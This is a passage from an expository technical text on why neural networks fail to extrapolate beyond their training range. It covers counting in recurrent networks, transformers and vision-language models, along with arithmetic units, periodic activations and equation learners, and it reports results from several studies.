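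*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* by Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for networks with a genetic algorithm. The program made random changes to 125,000 small networks over 25,000 generations and kept those with better minimum description length (MDL) scores. With 500 training strings, the selected networks scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ, on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and on aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, which requires adding two counts. The networks were small enough for the researchers to prove that they work at every length, which no finite test could show.

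MDL did not always produce the better network. With only 100 training strings, the evolved network for aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ scored 68.6%, compared with 99.8% for the best conventionally trained one. The choice of code also built in part of the solution. Linear units added nothing to the description length, and a linear unit that feeds its own value back with a weight of 1 is an exact counter. Description length is thus another inductive bias, and it helps here because the code gives counters short descriptions.

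### What attention can count

A transformer uses attention instead of a cell that it updates letter by letter. The attention weights add up to 1, so each token receives a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, not a sum. In language models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If 18 of 40 tokens are a's and all the weights are equal, the average contains the fraction 18/40, or 0.45, the same as for 9 a's among 20 tokens.

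To recover the number 18, the network also needs the length. A special token at the start can supply it, because its share of an equal average over n tokens is 1/n. Later layers must then divide k/n by 1/n to get k, and a perceptron would usually learn division only within its training range. The task also requires more precision as the string grows, because one additional a changes the fraction by 0.025 among 40 tokens but by only 0.0025 among 400.

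If the string consists only of a's, with no start token or positional encoding, the average is the same after 5 letters as after 50, so the network cannot count the letters even in strings it trained on. Comparing two counts is easier, because k₁/n is larger than k₂/n exactly when k₁ is larger than k₂, whatever the length n.

### Testing inductive counting

Children learning to count eventually grasp that the next number word always means one more item. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether networks can learn this. The networks read a row of a's and gave the running count at each one. They trained on rows of up to 50 a's and were tested on rows of 51 to 100.

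Strings longer than those in training pose three difficulties for a transformer. They contain positions without a trained encoding, they require output words such as "73" that were never answers in training, and they contain more items. Chang and Bisk wanted to isolate the effect of having more items. To train the encodings of later positions, they started the numbering of each training string at a random position. For the output words, they first added the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 to the training data. The networks learned to reproduce this sequence perfectly, but their accuracy on strings of 51 to 100 a's was still zero.

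Two other methods worked better. In the helper-token task, the networks also saw up to 100 b's, which Chang and Bisk compare to counting apples after learning to count more bananas. In the shifted-start task, the network started counting from a number given before the a's. A count might run from 60 to 87, for example, so the network learns the larger number words although no string has more than 50 a's.

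They also tried counting modulo 10, where the answer returns to 0 after 9, and selective counting, where each token's answer is the number of identical tokens so far. In selective counting, no kind of token appeared more than ten times even in the tests, so the test sequences were longer than those in training but required only counts the models had already seen.

The transformers differed in their positional encodings. A sinusoidal encoding adds fixed sine and cosine values to the tokens, and a learned one adds a trainable vector for each position. A rotary encoding rotates the vectors that determine the attention weights, and a scalar encoding stores the position in a single number. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer networks beyond the training length, in the best of five runs.

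| Network | Helper token | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no encoding | 100% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 71.7% | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned | 69.3% | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, rotary | 100% | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| Transformer, scalar | 99.8% | 83.8% | 12.1% | 98.2% |
| Elman network (simple recurrent network) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
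| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.9% |
| Mamba | 76.5% | 97.5% | 16.6% | 97.0% |
| RWKV-v6 | 100% | 93.8% | 12.8% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because Chang and Bisk also reported each run's result at its best point in training. On the shifted-start task, the median of the five runs was 30.7% for the scalar encoding and 51.7% for Mamba. The LSTM's median was 100% on every task.

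### Positional encodings as an inductive bias

No encoding was best on every task. Counting modulo 10 requires a network to find the first token and subtract its position from the current position, modulo 10. Networks with sinusoidal or learned encodings did this. Their internal representations formed ten clusters, one for each final digit of the position, so a new position falls into an existing cluster.

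A rotary encoding changes only the attention weights, not the information that attention averages. When all the tokens are identical, every weighted average is the same, so the network cannot identify the first token. This explains why the rotary network failed at counting modulo 10 even within the training range. An explicit start token restored its accuracy within that range to 100%, but accuracy on longer strings rose only to 41.6%.

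Positions are irrelevant in selective counting, so a good network should ignore them. A transformer without a positional encoding has no encoded positions to ignore. Chang and Bisk suspect that the rotary encoding did badly because it favours nearby tokens and the rest of the network cannot easily undo this bias.

The rotary network scored 98.9% on the shifted-start task, but what it learned works only a little beyond its training range and so is not real inductive counting. With the same training length of 50, its accuracy fell to 22.1% on test strings of 200 letters. After training on strings of 25, it scored 84.3% on strings of 50 and 11.4% on strings of 200.

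### Recurrent networks old and new

The LSTM's perfect scores do not show whether it can count beyond the totals it stored in training, because none of these tests required it to. In the shifted-start task, a recurrent network can store the current number and learn which number comes next. Every step up to 100 occurred in training, including the step from 86 to 87 in strings that started at 60. The helper-token task also covered totals up to 100, and counting modulo 10 needs only ten states. The drift in aⁿbⁿ suggests that an LSTM might fail at larger totals, such as 1,000.

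The results do show the advantage of recurrence. A recurrent network can process a 73rd letter in the same way as a 23rd if its stored number is one that occurred in training. A transformer can build on earlier results only in a higher layer, so a four-layer transformer cannot add 1 seventy-three times in succession and has to derive the total in some other way.

S4 and Mamba are state-space models, recurrent networks whose state changes by a linear rule. RWKV-v6 keeps a running average that gives older items less weight. Both designs allow faster, parallel training. Chang and Bisk suspect that they count less reliably because their simpler updates make them less expressive. The lack of a nonlinear step cannot be the whole reason, since adding 1 is linear and S4 scored 100% on three of the tasks. For RWKV-v6, the averaging is a more likely cause, because it loses the total much as attention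 does.

### Which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a transformer can extend some kinds of counting to longer inputs. They describe tasks in C-RASP, a small programming language that fits what transformers can compute. A program can count earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. It can also refer to nearby positions or to a repeating cycle of positions. The following steps recognise aⁿbⁿ:

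- A(i) = the number of a's up to position i.
- B(i) = the number of b's up to position i.
- V(i) = the number of a's up to position i that come after a b.
- Accept the string if A = B and V = 0 at its last position.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each length n, chooses a transformer that is exactly right on all inputs up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest possible score on a measure of complexity. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for all sufficiently large n, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and the learner rejects each wrong one once the training inputs are long enough to include one of its mistakes.

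C-RASP can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ and correctly nested brackets, and it can determine which of two letters is more common, but not whether the number of a's in a mixed string is even (parity). On a similar task, selective counting modulo 4, the best of Chang and Bisk's transformers scored 98.2% on longer strings. But no token appeared more than ten times in that task, so a network could memorise the right answer for each count.

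The theory's predictions have held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues studied 17 simple formal languages, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings up to length 50 handled lengths of 101 to 150 in the 13 languages but failed in the other four. The researchers had adjusted the training settings to work up to length 100, so only the extrapolation beyond that length was blind. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extended the comparison to training lengths of 200 and test lengths of 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell with length for the others, regardless of the networks' random starting values.

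*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the distinction to plans that add coloured objects to a bag and remove them. If additions and removals of a colour must alternate, a network can determine whether the colour is in the bag by comparing the number of each. If a plan may add a colour that is already there, these counts are no longer enough. The network must then find the last action that changed anything, which C-RASP cannot express.

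### Comparing counts and naming them

Transformers that extend aⁿbⁿ to longer strings may still be unable to output the number of a's in a string. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* by Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) helps explain why. In their proofs, a short string can substitute for a long one if attention produces nearly the same averages for both. For example, a string with 300 a's and 200 b's has the same proportions as one with 3 a's and 2 b's. If a network correctly identifies a as the more common letter in the short string, it will do so in the long one. But if the task is to output the number of a's, the correct answers are 3 and 300, so a correct answer on the short string doesn't show that the network will be right on the long one.

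C-RASP can express "the number of a's is 73", because 73 is a sum of ones. The theorem therefore also covers a network that outputs counts up to 100. But it guarantees success only above some training length, and if that length exceeds 100, as it may, training would already cover every count the network can output.

Izzo and colleagues calculate how long the training strings may have to be. For a transformer with one layer and limited numerical precision, a sufficient length is of the order of

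max(2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²).

In the first term, p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. In the second, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is the distance over which exact positions matter, and ε is the tolerated error. Doubling the number of different tokens multiplies the second term by 64. This is an upper bound, so a network may need much shorter examples, but it helps explain why a task with many different tokens or a long cycle may need longer ones.

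*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. It also describes an awkward consequence for a family of tasks called PARITYₖ, one for each number k. C-RASP can express all of them, so the theory predicts success on each, even though it predicts failure on parity itself. A guarantee that applies only above an unknown training length may therefore have little practical value.

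### Writing down each step

A language model can also write down the running total after each item and read it back. This gives a transformer something like a recurrent network's stored number, since it only has to find the latest total and add 1. Izzo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues in which transformers failed on longer versions of certain reasoning problems unless they used a scratchpad, a space for intermediate results.

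The model must still produce the correct next number. Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, trained perceptrons to give the successor of each number from 0 to 98, using a random 80% of the numbers for training. When every number had its own input and output unit, the network got every training example right and none of the held-out ones. When it received the tens and ones digits separately, it scored 93% on the training examples and 24% on the held-out ones. Most of the held-out numbers lay between training numbers, so even the 24% did not require counting past the end of the training range.

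Writing numbers in digits at least makes a general rule possible, because the step from 7 to 8 is the same in 57 as in 947. If every number is instead a separate token, the vocabulary must grow with the count. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, which extends C-RASP with a guarantee for growing vocabularies, though again only for an idealised learner. The written record also grows with every item, so the model must find the latest total in a text that may be longer than any in training.

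## Counting with large vision-language models

Users can ask a large vision-language model (VLM) to count the objects in a picture and write down each step. Developers pretrain these models on images and text from the web, which surely include pictures of 18 objects and of many more. Outsiders don't know how many of these pictures there are, or how often the accompanying text gives the right number. The training range has no known upper limit, so a wrong count doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to extrapolate. If pretraining on this scale were enough to teach counting, developers wouldn't need to build an assumption about counting into the model.

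### Accuracy by number of objects

*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting in images, text and audio. The models did well on some basic tasks but much worse on the hardest questions and on those that require reasoning.

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of objects. It tested nine models on pictures of black dots on a white background and on two sets of photographs, one with 2 to 10 objects per image and one with 8 to 80. The dot limit in the table is the largest number of dots up to which a model gave the exact count about 80% of the time. The other columns give the share of exact answers. All scores date from October 2026, and the models answered with a single number at low reasoning effort.

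| Model | Dot limit | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14.0% |
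| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22.0% |

Some of the dot limits are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 3 to 20, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 50 to 200. The gap between the best models and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but even the best counted correctly in only about 20% of the photographs with 61 to 80 objects.

A model may also reason before it gives a direct answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for pictures with 150 dots, so it may have counted step by step. When Jia and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5 mini, the model's limit fell from 7 dots to 2.

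Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoScope*, asked eight open VLMs to count cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks in aerial photographs. Most of the models undercounted by at least 20% on average once a picture contained 6 to 10 objects. The average error of Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within 15% for up to five objects and reached −57% above 160. About three quarters of its answers for more than 80 objects were multiples of ten, which suggests that it was estimating rather than counting. Deng and colleagues define a model's counting horizon as the number of objects up to which it counts with little bias.

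### Perception or extrapolation?

A model may undercount because it fails to detect some objects, or because it detects them and still cannot produce the right number. Pang and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in Qwen3-VL-32B, using small Go boards with 0 to 20 black stones. Accuracy dropped above 5 stones and approached zero by 15. Yet, as in the small network they had trained, the number of stones could still be recovered from the output of the image-processing part, with an average error below 0.1. This information remained almost intact through the first 40 layers of the language part, so the failure came later.

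The small network was trained on boards with up to 49 stones. When it got larger numbers wrong, it tended to answer 49, 5 or 6, or to give no answer. The answers of 49 fit the rule min(n, 49), where n is the number of stones. When the network had to judge whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters, it was still right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though a rough sense of quantity might be enough for that.

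Pang and colleagues conclude that more data will not solve the problem and that models need a built-in bias towards a shared representation of number for images and text. The evidence for an extrapolation failure is strong for the small network but weaker for Qwen3-VL, because nobody kept pictures of 6 to 20 objects out of its training data. Qwen3-VL may have learned poorly from numbers that were in the data. The two best Gemini models also counted up to about 150 dots, although without the white stones that served as distractors on the Go boards. The low limit is therefore not common to all VLMs, but it is unknown whether data, design or hidden reasoning explains the Gemini results.

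Deng and colleagues cite three other studies from 2026 that looked inside VLMs. Che and colleagues found a counting circuit, a group of components shared by several visual reasoning tasks, that gives precise results for small numbers and noisy ones for large numbers. In a second study, they found that the internal representations of neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number of objects grows, and that adding a convolutional module reduces the problem. Fu and colleagues could read the number of objects from early layers of the image-processing part, while differences in accuracy between models corresponded to differences in the language part. All three studies are compatible with a failure after perception.

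In large aerial photographs, however, perception is clearly part of the problem. When Deng and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B crops of 256 by 256 pixels, enlarged threefold, its counts stayed within 21% of the true number for up to 160 objects. On crops of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels at their original scale, its counts were 42% too low even for one or two objects, and numbers that small cannot be outside any model's training range.

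Deng and colleagues summarise the answers with a formula,

c(n) = a · n^γ,

where n is the true number of objects and c(n) the expected answer. If γ is 1, the model misses the same share of objects however many there are, as one would expect if some are simply too hard to detect. If γ is below 1, the share grows with the number. For Qwen3-VL-8B, γ was 0.76 over all crops in the first of two test sets, but crops with more objects were also larger. Within a single crop size, it was between 0.84 and 0.99 for crops of up to 2,048 pixels. For the largest of these, a was 0.50 and γ was 0.95, so the answers were roughly half the true number, whether there were 20 objects or 100. These fits leave out answers of zero, but they suggest that much of this model's counting horizon comes from the size of the view.

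### Asking a model to list, point or reason

The easiest way to add a counting procedure is to request it in the prompt. Deng and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to list every object with its position before giving a total. On 240 aerial crops with up to 20 objects, 17.5% of the answers were exact, compared with 16.3% for the direct question. A version of the model trained to reason reached 20.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Asking for a box around each object gave worse results, because the lists often ran on until they reached the length limit.

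Jia and colleagues gave models a tool for marking objects. The model names a position, a program draws a numbered mark there and returns the picture, and the model adds more marks or answers. The tool resembles the memory map that Gupta and colleagues used for counting one object at a time, but the VLMs had no training in using the tool. With marking, Qwen3-VL-32B improved reliably on photographs with 2 to 10 objects (from 65.6% to 78.9%), as did Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on dots (from 36% to 50%). No model improved reliably on photographs with 8 to 80 objects, and GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18% on dots.

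Pointing accuracy explains much of the difference. GPT-5 mini's successful marks were typically off by 4% of the picture's shorter side, compared with less than 0.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Models that pointed accurately mostly erred by missing objects. On the more crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 29 of every 100 objects unmarked but placed fewer than two duplicate marks.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had equally mixed effects. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 23% to 41% on the fuller photographs but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22% on dots. It also reduced the dot limit of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 150 to 80. Jia and colleagues read 30 of that model's replies for pictures with at least 80 dots. In six, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six totals were right. In the other 24, it split the picture into regions without being told to, estimated the number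 of dots in each and added the estimates. Only eight of those totals were right, and on average they were 7.2 too low because the undercounts for the regions accumulated.

A program can split the picture instead. Jia and colleagues cut each picture into four overlapping tiles, had the model point to the objects in each, and removed duplicates from the overlaps. This worked well for sparse dots with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but accuracy on the fuller photographs was 3%. Objects cut by the tile borders were counted twice, and the model often pointed to nonexistent objects in empty tiles.

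### Cutting around the objects

*LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) avoids cutting through objects by letting the cuts bend. A language model first picks out what to count, such as "brown eggs", from the question. An object detector finds the area that contains the eggs, and a program crops the picture to it. The detector then draws a box around each possible egg, and a segmentation network marks the egg's pixels.

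To place the cuts, the program projects points from the marked objects onto the horizontal axis and groups them into clusters. Each gap between two clusters marks where a vertical cut will go. A path-finding algorithm then treats the objects as obstacles and draws a line around them from the top of the picture to the bottom. The VLM counts the objects in each unmarked piece, and the program adds the counts.

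The detector uses a low threshold, so it produces many false boxes. These do little harm because they only stop the program from cutting through something irrelevant. Counting the marked objects directly would be much less accurate, as that method had an average error of 44.1 objects on the full test set of FSC-147, the collection from which Jia and colleagues took their fuller photographs. The table gives the average errors of three VLMs from 2024 and 2025 on this collection and on Emoji-Count, a test with up to six similar kinds of emoji in each picture.

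| Model | FSC-147, whole picture | FSC-147, LVLM-Count | Emoji-Count, whole picture | Emoji-Count, LVLM-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 17.9 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.6 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 78.1 | 24.4 |

GroundingREC, a network trained specifically to count, had an error of 10.1 on FSC-147, the dataset it was trained on, but 143.2 on the emoji. Broad pretraining helps here because the VLMs can tell the emoji apart, and the procedure then makes their counts more accurate.

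LVLM-Count needs two extra pretrained networks and one VLM query per piece of the image, and the queries take up most of the running time. The VLM also sometimes reports objects in pieces that have none. More fundamentally, the number of cuts depends on the gaps between objects, not on how many objects the VLM can count. If 40 objects are spread evenly enough to form one cluster, LVLM-Count makes no cuts.

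### Splitting only crowded views

Two other methods use an initial count to decide when to split a picture. CountGD++, which Amini-Naieni and Zisserman published in 2026, belongs to a family of networks trained specifically to count whatever a text or an example image specifies. According to Deng and colleagues, it first counts the whole picture and crops it adaptively only if it finds at least 800 objects. The high threshold saves computation on ordinary pictures, but a crowded picture is not cropped if the network undercounts it and finds fewer than 800.

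GeoScope, the method of Deng and colleagues, uses a threshold of five with an ordinary VLM, in most of their tests Qwen3-VL-8B. It answers a counting question as follows:

1. A language model that receives only the question translates it into a short program, such as "count red cars in the lower right part of the image".
2. Ordinary software runs the program and selects the region. If the question names a place, the VLM first has to find it.
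3. The VLM counts the objects in that region. The software accepts an answer from one to five, and also a zero if it did not have to shrink the region to show it to the VLM.
4. Otherwise it cuts the region into quarters, or into halves if it is elongated, and repeats step 3 for each piece. It stops after five rounds of cutting, or when further cuts would make the pieces smaller than about 256 pixels.
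5. The software adds the counts of the pieces.

The formula c(n) = a · n^γ predicts how much splitting a picture raises the answer. With the values for Qwen3-VL-8B (a = 1.36, γ = 0.76), the expected answer for 40 objects is about 22. If the picture is split into quarters with 10 objects each, the expected answers are about 8 per quarter, or 31 in total. In general, a split multiplies the expected answer by Σ(nₖ/n)^γ, where nₖ is the number of objects in piece k. For pictures with 6 to 160 objects, the observed median increases were close to this prediction. Above 160, the answers roughly doubled, compared with a predicted factor of 1.3, because the enlarged pieces revealed objects that had been too small to detect.

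Each empty piece adds about 1.6 false objects to the count, so splitting a picture into quarters adds about three if its only two objects are in different quarters. GeoScope therefore does not split every picture. A fixed grid of 16 cells gave 2.6 times the true number for pictures with one or two objects. Over all pictures, though, it was about as accurate as GeoScope's rule and needed about as many VLM calls.

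Unlike S-DCNet, GeoScope does not bring most counts into a range where the counter is reliable. About nine in ten objects ended up in pieces containing more than five objects, mostly because the pieces were already too small to split again. The threshold also matters little, with median errors of 37%, 35% and 33% at thresholds of 3, 5 and 8.

Deng and colleagues tested GeoScope on UHR-Micro, a benchmark of aerial photographs about 4,800 pixels wide. An answer scores 1 − |error|/true number, or zero if that is negative. The table gives average scores from 2026, as percentages.

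| Method | Whole image | Specified region |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.1 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with GeoScope, no splitting | 24.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with GeoScope | 40.5 | 49.3 |

A small open model using the procedure scored higher than three much stronger models without it. Splitting produced nearly all the gain on whole images. For specified regions, most of the gain came from cropping, which improves perception by showing the objects at a higher resolution.

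The advantage is less clear on MME-RealWorld, a multiple-choice test. GeoScope raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the test's aerial counting questions from 25.2% to 36.6%. But one option is that the image does not show the number, and the model often chose it although it is almost never correct. Without that option, the model alone scored 35.5%, which is not significantly different from GeoScope. Most of these questions also involve five or fewer objects, which limits how much splitting can help.

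A counting question on this test took a median of seven VLM calls, and crowded regions took many more. Replacing the VLM with an object detector did not work well. On aerial crops, three detectors had median errors of 72% to 88%, compared with 33% for GeoScope's procedure. GeoScope fails when the VLM finds the wrong place in step 2, because the software then adds up counts from the wrong region. On UHR-Micro questions that describe the place or the kind of object in words, GeoScope was no better than the VLM alone.

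## Other assumptions that carry a model past its training range

Splitting a picture into parts helps a model count because the total is the sum of the parts' counts, however large those counts are. Designers can similarly build in the assumption that the answer comes from exact arithmetic, that a curve repeats, that an object stays the same when it moves, or that random variation enters a process at a particular point.

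### Units that do arithmetic

Perceptrons fail to extrapolate even when they only have to copy a number. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small perceptrons to output the number they received. The training numbers lay between −5 and 5, and the test numbers between −20 and 20. Errors grew rapidly outside the training range, most of all with strongly curved activation functions such as tanh. In *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, Turcu and Fatehi (2024) saw a similar failure in recurrent networks adding two numbers. Networks with tanh-like units did worse on new pairs, even when both numbers had occurred separately in training, while networks with purely linear units learned to add and generalized very well.

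Trask and colleagues designed a linear unit for this purpose, the neural accumulator (NAC). It computes weighted sums of its inputs, a = Wx, with weights of the form

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂).

Here Ŵ and M̂ are learned, σ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This form favours weights close to −1, 0 or 1, so the unit tends to subtract an input, ignore it or add it. With weights of 1, 0 and 1, it adds the first and third inputs, whether they are 3 and 5 or 3,000 and 5,000.

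The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) can also multiply, because adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε)), y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m.

The small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero, and the learned gate g, between 0 and 1, selects between the sum a and the product m.

One of the tests involved counting. A recurrent network read a series of handwritten digits and had to report how often each digit from 0 to 9 had occurred. A convolutional network learned to recognise the digits at the same time, from the counts alone. After training on series of 10 images, a network with a NAC had an average error of 0.12 on new series of that length and 3.32 on series of 1,000. An LSTM's error rose from 0.79 to 198.5. (The last figure is hard to interpret. Each digit occurs about 100 times in 1,000 images, so a network that always answered 0 should be off by only about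 100 per digit.)

### Why the first units were hard to train

In the tests by Trask and colleagues, the NALU multiplied numbers outside its training range with almost no error. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, trained it from 100 different random starting points and found that it rarely learned the right operation. They identified several causes:

- At the start of training, the expected gradient for M̂ is zero, so the weights receive little guidance.
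- The gate settled on addition or multiplication almost at random. Once it has chosen the wrong one, the right one gets no training signal.
- The multiplying part computes the product of (|xᵢ| + ε) raised to the power wᵢ, and a negative power means division. If an input is 0, ε is 0.001 and the weight is −1, the result is 1,000. Training has to avoid such explosions even when the task involves no division.

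Their neural addition unit (NAU) is a plain weighted sum. Training clips each weight to between −1 and 1 and adds a penalty of min(|w|, 1 − |w|), which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. Their neural multiplication unit (NMU) keeps each weight between 0 and 1 and computes

y = Π (wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ).

A weight of 1 multiplies the result by xᵢ, and a weight of 0 multiplies it by 1. For the inputs 3, 5 and 7 with weights 1, 1 and 0, the result is 3 × 5 × 1 = 15. Unlike the NALU, this unit also handles negative numbers correctly.

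In the main test, a network received 100 numbers and had to sum two fixed groups of them, then add, subtract or multiply the two sums. The numbers lay between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in testing. The table shows how often each design found a nearly exact solution. For the NAC, the multiplication column shows results for the multiplying part of the NALU without the gate.

| Network | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
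|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| NAC | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| NAU, followed by NMU for multiplication | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The strict success criterion explains part of the contrast with the earlier results. A solution had to be about as accurate as one whose weights were off by 0.00001.

The new units train reliably partly because they can do less. The NMU cannot divide, and Madsen and Johansen did not solve the problem of the gate, so a designer has to choose where the network adds and where it multiplies. Later designs restored some of these abilities. *Neural Power Units* (2020) adds division, and *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) describes an improved NALU that restarts from new weights when training stalls. The training range also matters. No design learned to multiply from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2, presumably because multiplication is almost linear over such a narrow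 range, so a wrong solution fits nearly as well.

These units treat a number as a single quantity. Other networks work on its digits, and how far they appear to extrapolate depends heavily on the test. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, the Neural GPU multiplied randomly chosen numbers of 2,000 digits without error. But *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) puts the Neural GPU's robust range for multiplication at no more than 8 digits, because it fails on longer numbers with regular patterns. The agents in that paper learn from the intermediate steps of a calculation, much as Gupta and colleagues trained a network on single counting steps. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports agents that trained on numbers of 3 to 5 digits and passed every test with repeated-digit numbers, such as 777…7, at 1,000 digits, the longest length tested. The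 researchers could also prove that the learned procedures are exact.

### Units that repeat

Aguilar and colleagues got a perceptron to continue a sine wave by giving it sine and cosine features as input. Designers can also put the repetition into the network's units. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that ReLU and tanh perceptrons, which end in straight lines or level off, cannot continue a periodic function indefinitely. They propose an activation function called Snake,

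Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency. Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative. A plain sine goes up and down, which creates many poor solutions where training can get stuck, and the added x is meant to prevent this. It does not stop a network from representing a purely periodic function, because two units can cancel it: Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2 sin²(ax)/a. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough network of such units can approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function at every x, however large.

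One experiment used 25 measurements of a person's body temperature, taken over ten days. ReLU and tanh networks trained on these measurements predicted that 20 days later the temperature would be above 39°C. The Snake network stayed within the normal range and correctly put the daily minimum at about 4 a.m., even though the training data contained no measurements between midnight and 8 a.m.

Periodic units can also fit cycles that do not continue. Ziyin and colleagues trained a Snake network on an index of US share prices from 1995 to January 2020 and tested it on the next four months. The Snake network's squared error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0113 for a ReLU network. It also predicted a recession lasting until early 2022, but US share prices rose to record highs before the end of 2020.

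The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, trained a single Snake unit to reproduce another Snake unit with a = 1. Although the starting value of a was between 0.7 and 1.3, only a small fraction of the runs reached 1. The rest stopped at nearby values where any small change made the fit worse. In larger networks, training often raised the frequency until the network could join the training points with almost straight pieces, which fit the training data well but were useless for extrapolation.

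Belcak and Wattenhofer also compared network designs on many kinds of periodic signals, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The networks trained on ten periods and had to continue the signal for five more on each side. The average squared error was 0.375 for Snake with a fixed frequency, 0.391 for Snake with a learned one, 0.209 for plain sine units and 0.071 for a GRU that predicted each value from the previous ones. Ziyin and colleagues had found Snake better than a recurrent network, but they compared the two on a single noisy sine wave.

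### Networks that search for an equation

A designer who doesn't know the right formula may still know what kinds of operation it contains. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, proposed the equation learner (EQL), a network whose units compute ordinary mathematical operations, so that the trained network can be read as a formula. Such a network might start from

y = w₁ sin(w₂x₁ + w₃) + w₄x₁x₂ + w₅x₂

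and learn the weights by gradient descent. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, leaving a short formula. If the formula is the true one and its constants are accurate, it holds at any distance from the training data.

*Informed Equation Learning* (2021) compared an ordinary perceptron with two equation learners. For most of the test formulas, which had four inputs, the region outside the training range was 15 times as large as the region inside it, as happens when the range of each input doubles (2⁴ − 1 = 15). All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The equation learners also found formulas that extrapolated, while the perceptron failed outside the training range on every difficult formula except one that is mostly zero there.

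A short formula that fits well may still be the wrong one. In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018), a version of the equation learner with division found the right formula for one test problem in every run, with an error of 0.01 outside the training range. On a harder problem it succeeded in only about half the runs, and the errors ranged from 0.07 to 1.04. Even this success rate depended on 40 data points from outside the training range, which the researchers used to choose among the trained networks. These points serve the same purpose as the strip of boundary data in the experiments by Aguilar and colleagues. If the true formula contains an operation that the network lacks, the search can only return a substitute that fits the training range.

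### Symmetry

A function with period p satisfies f(x + p) = f(x), so adding p to the input doesn't change the output. This is a simple symmetry, a change to the input that has a known effect on the correct output. Belcak and Wattenhofer built this symmetry into a ReLU perceptron by giving it x mod p, the remainder after dividing x by p. If p is 0.8, an input of 5.9 becomes 0.3, and the training data contains many such values.

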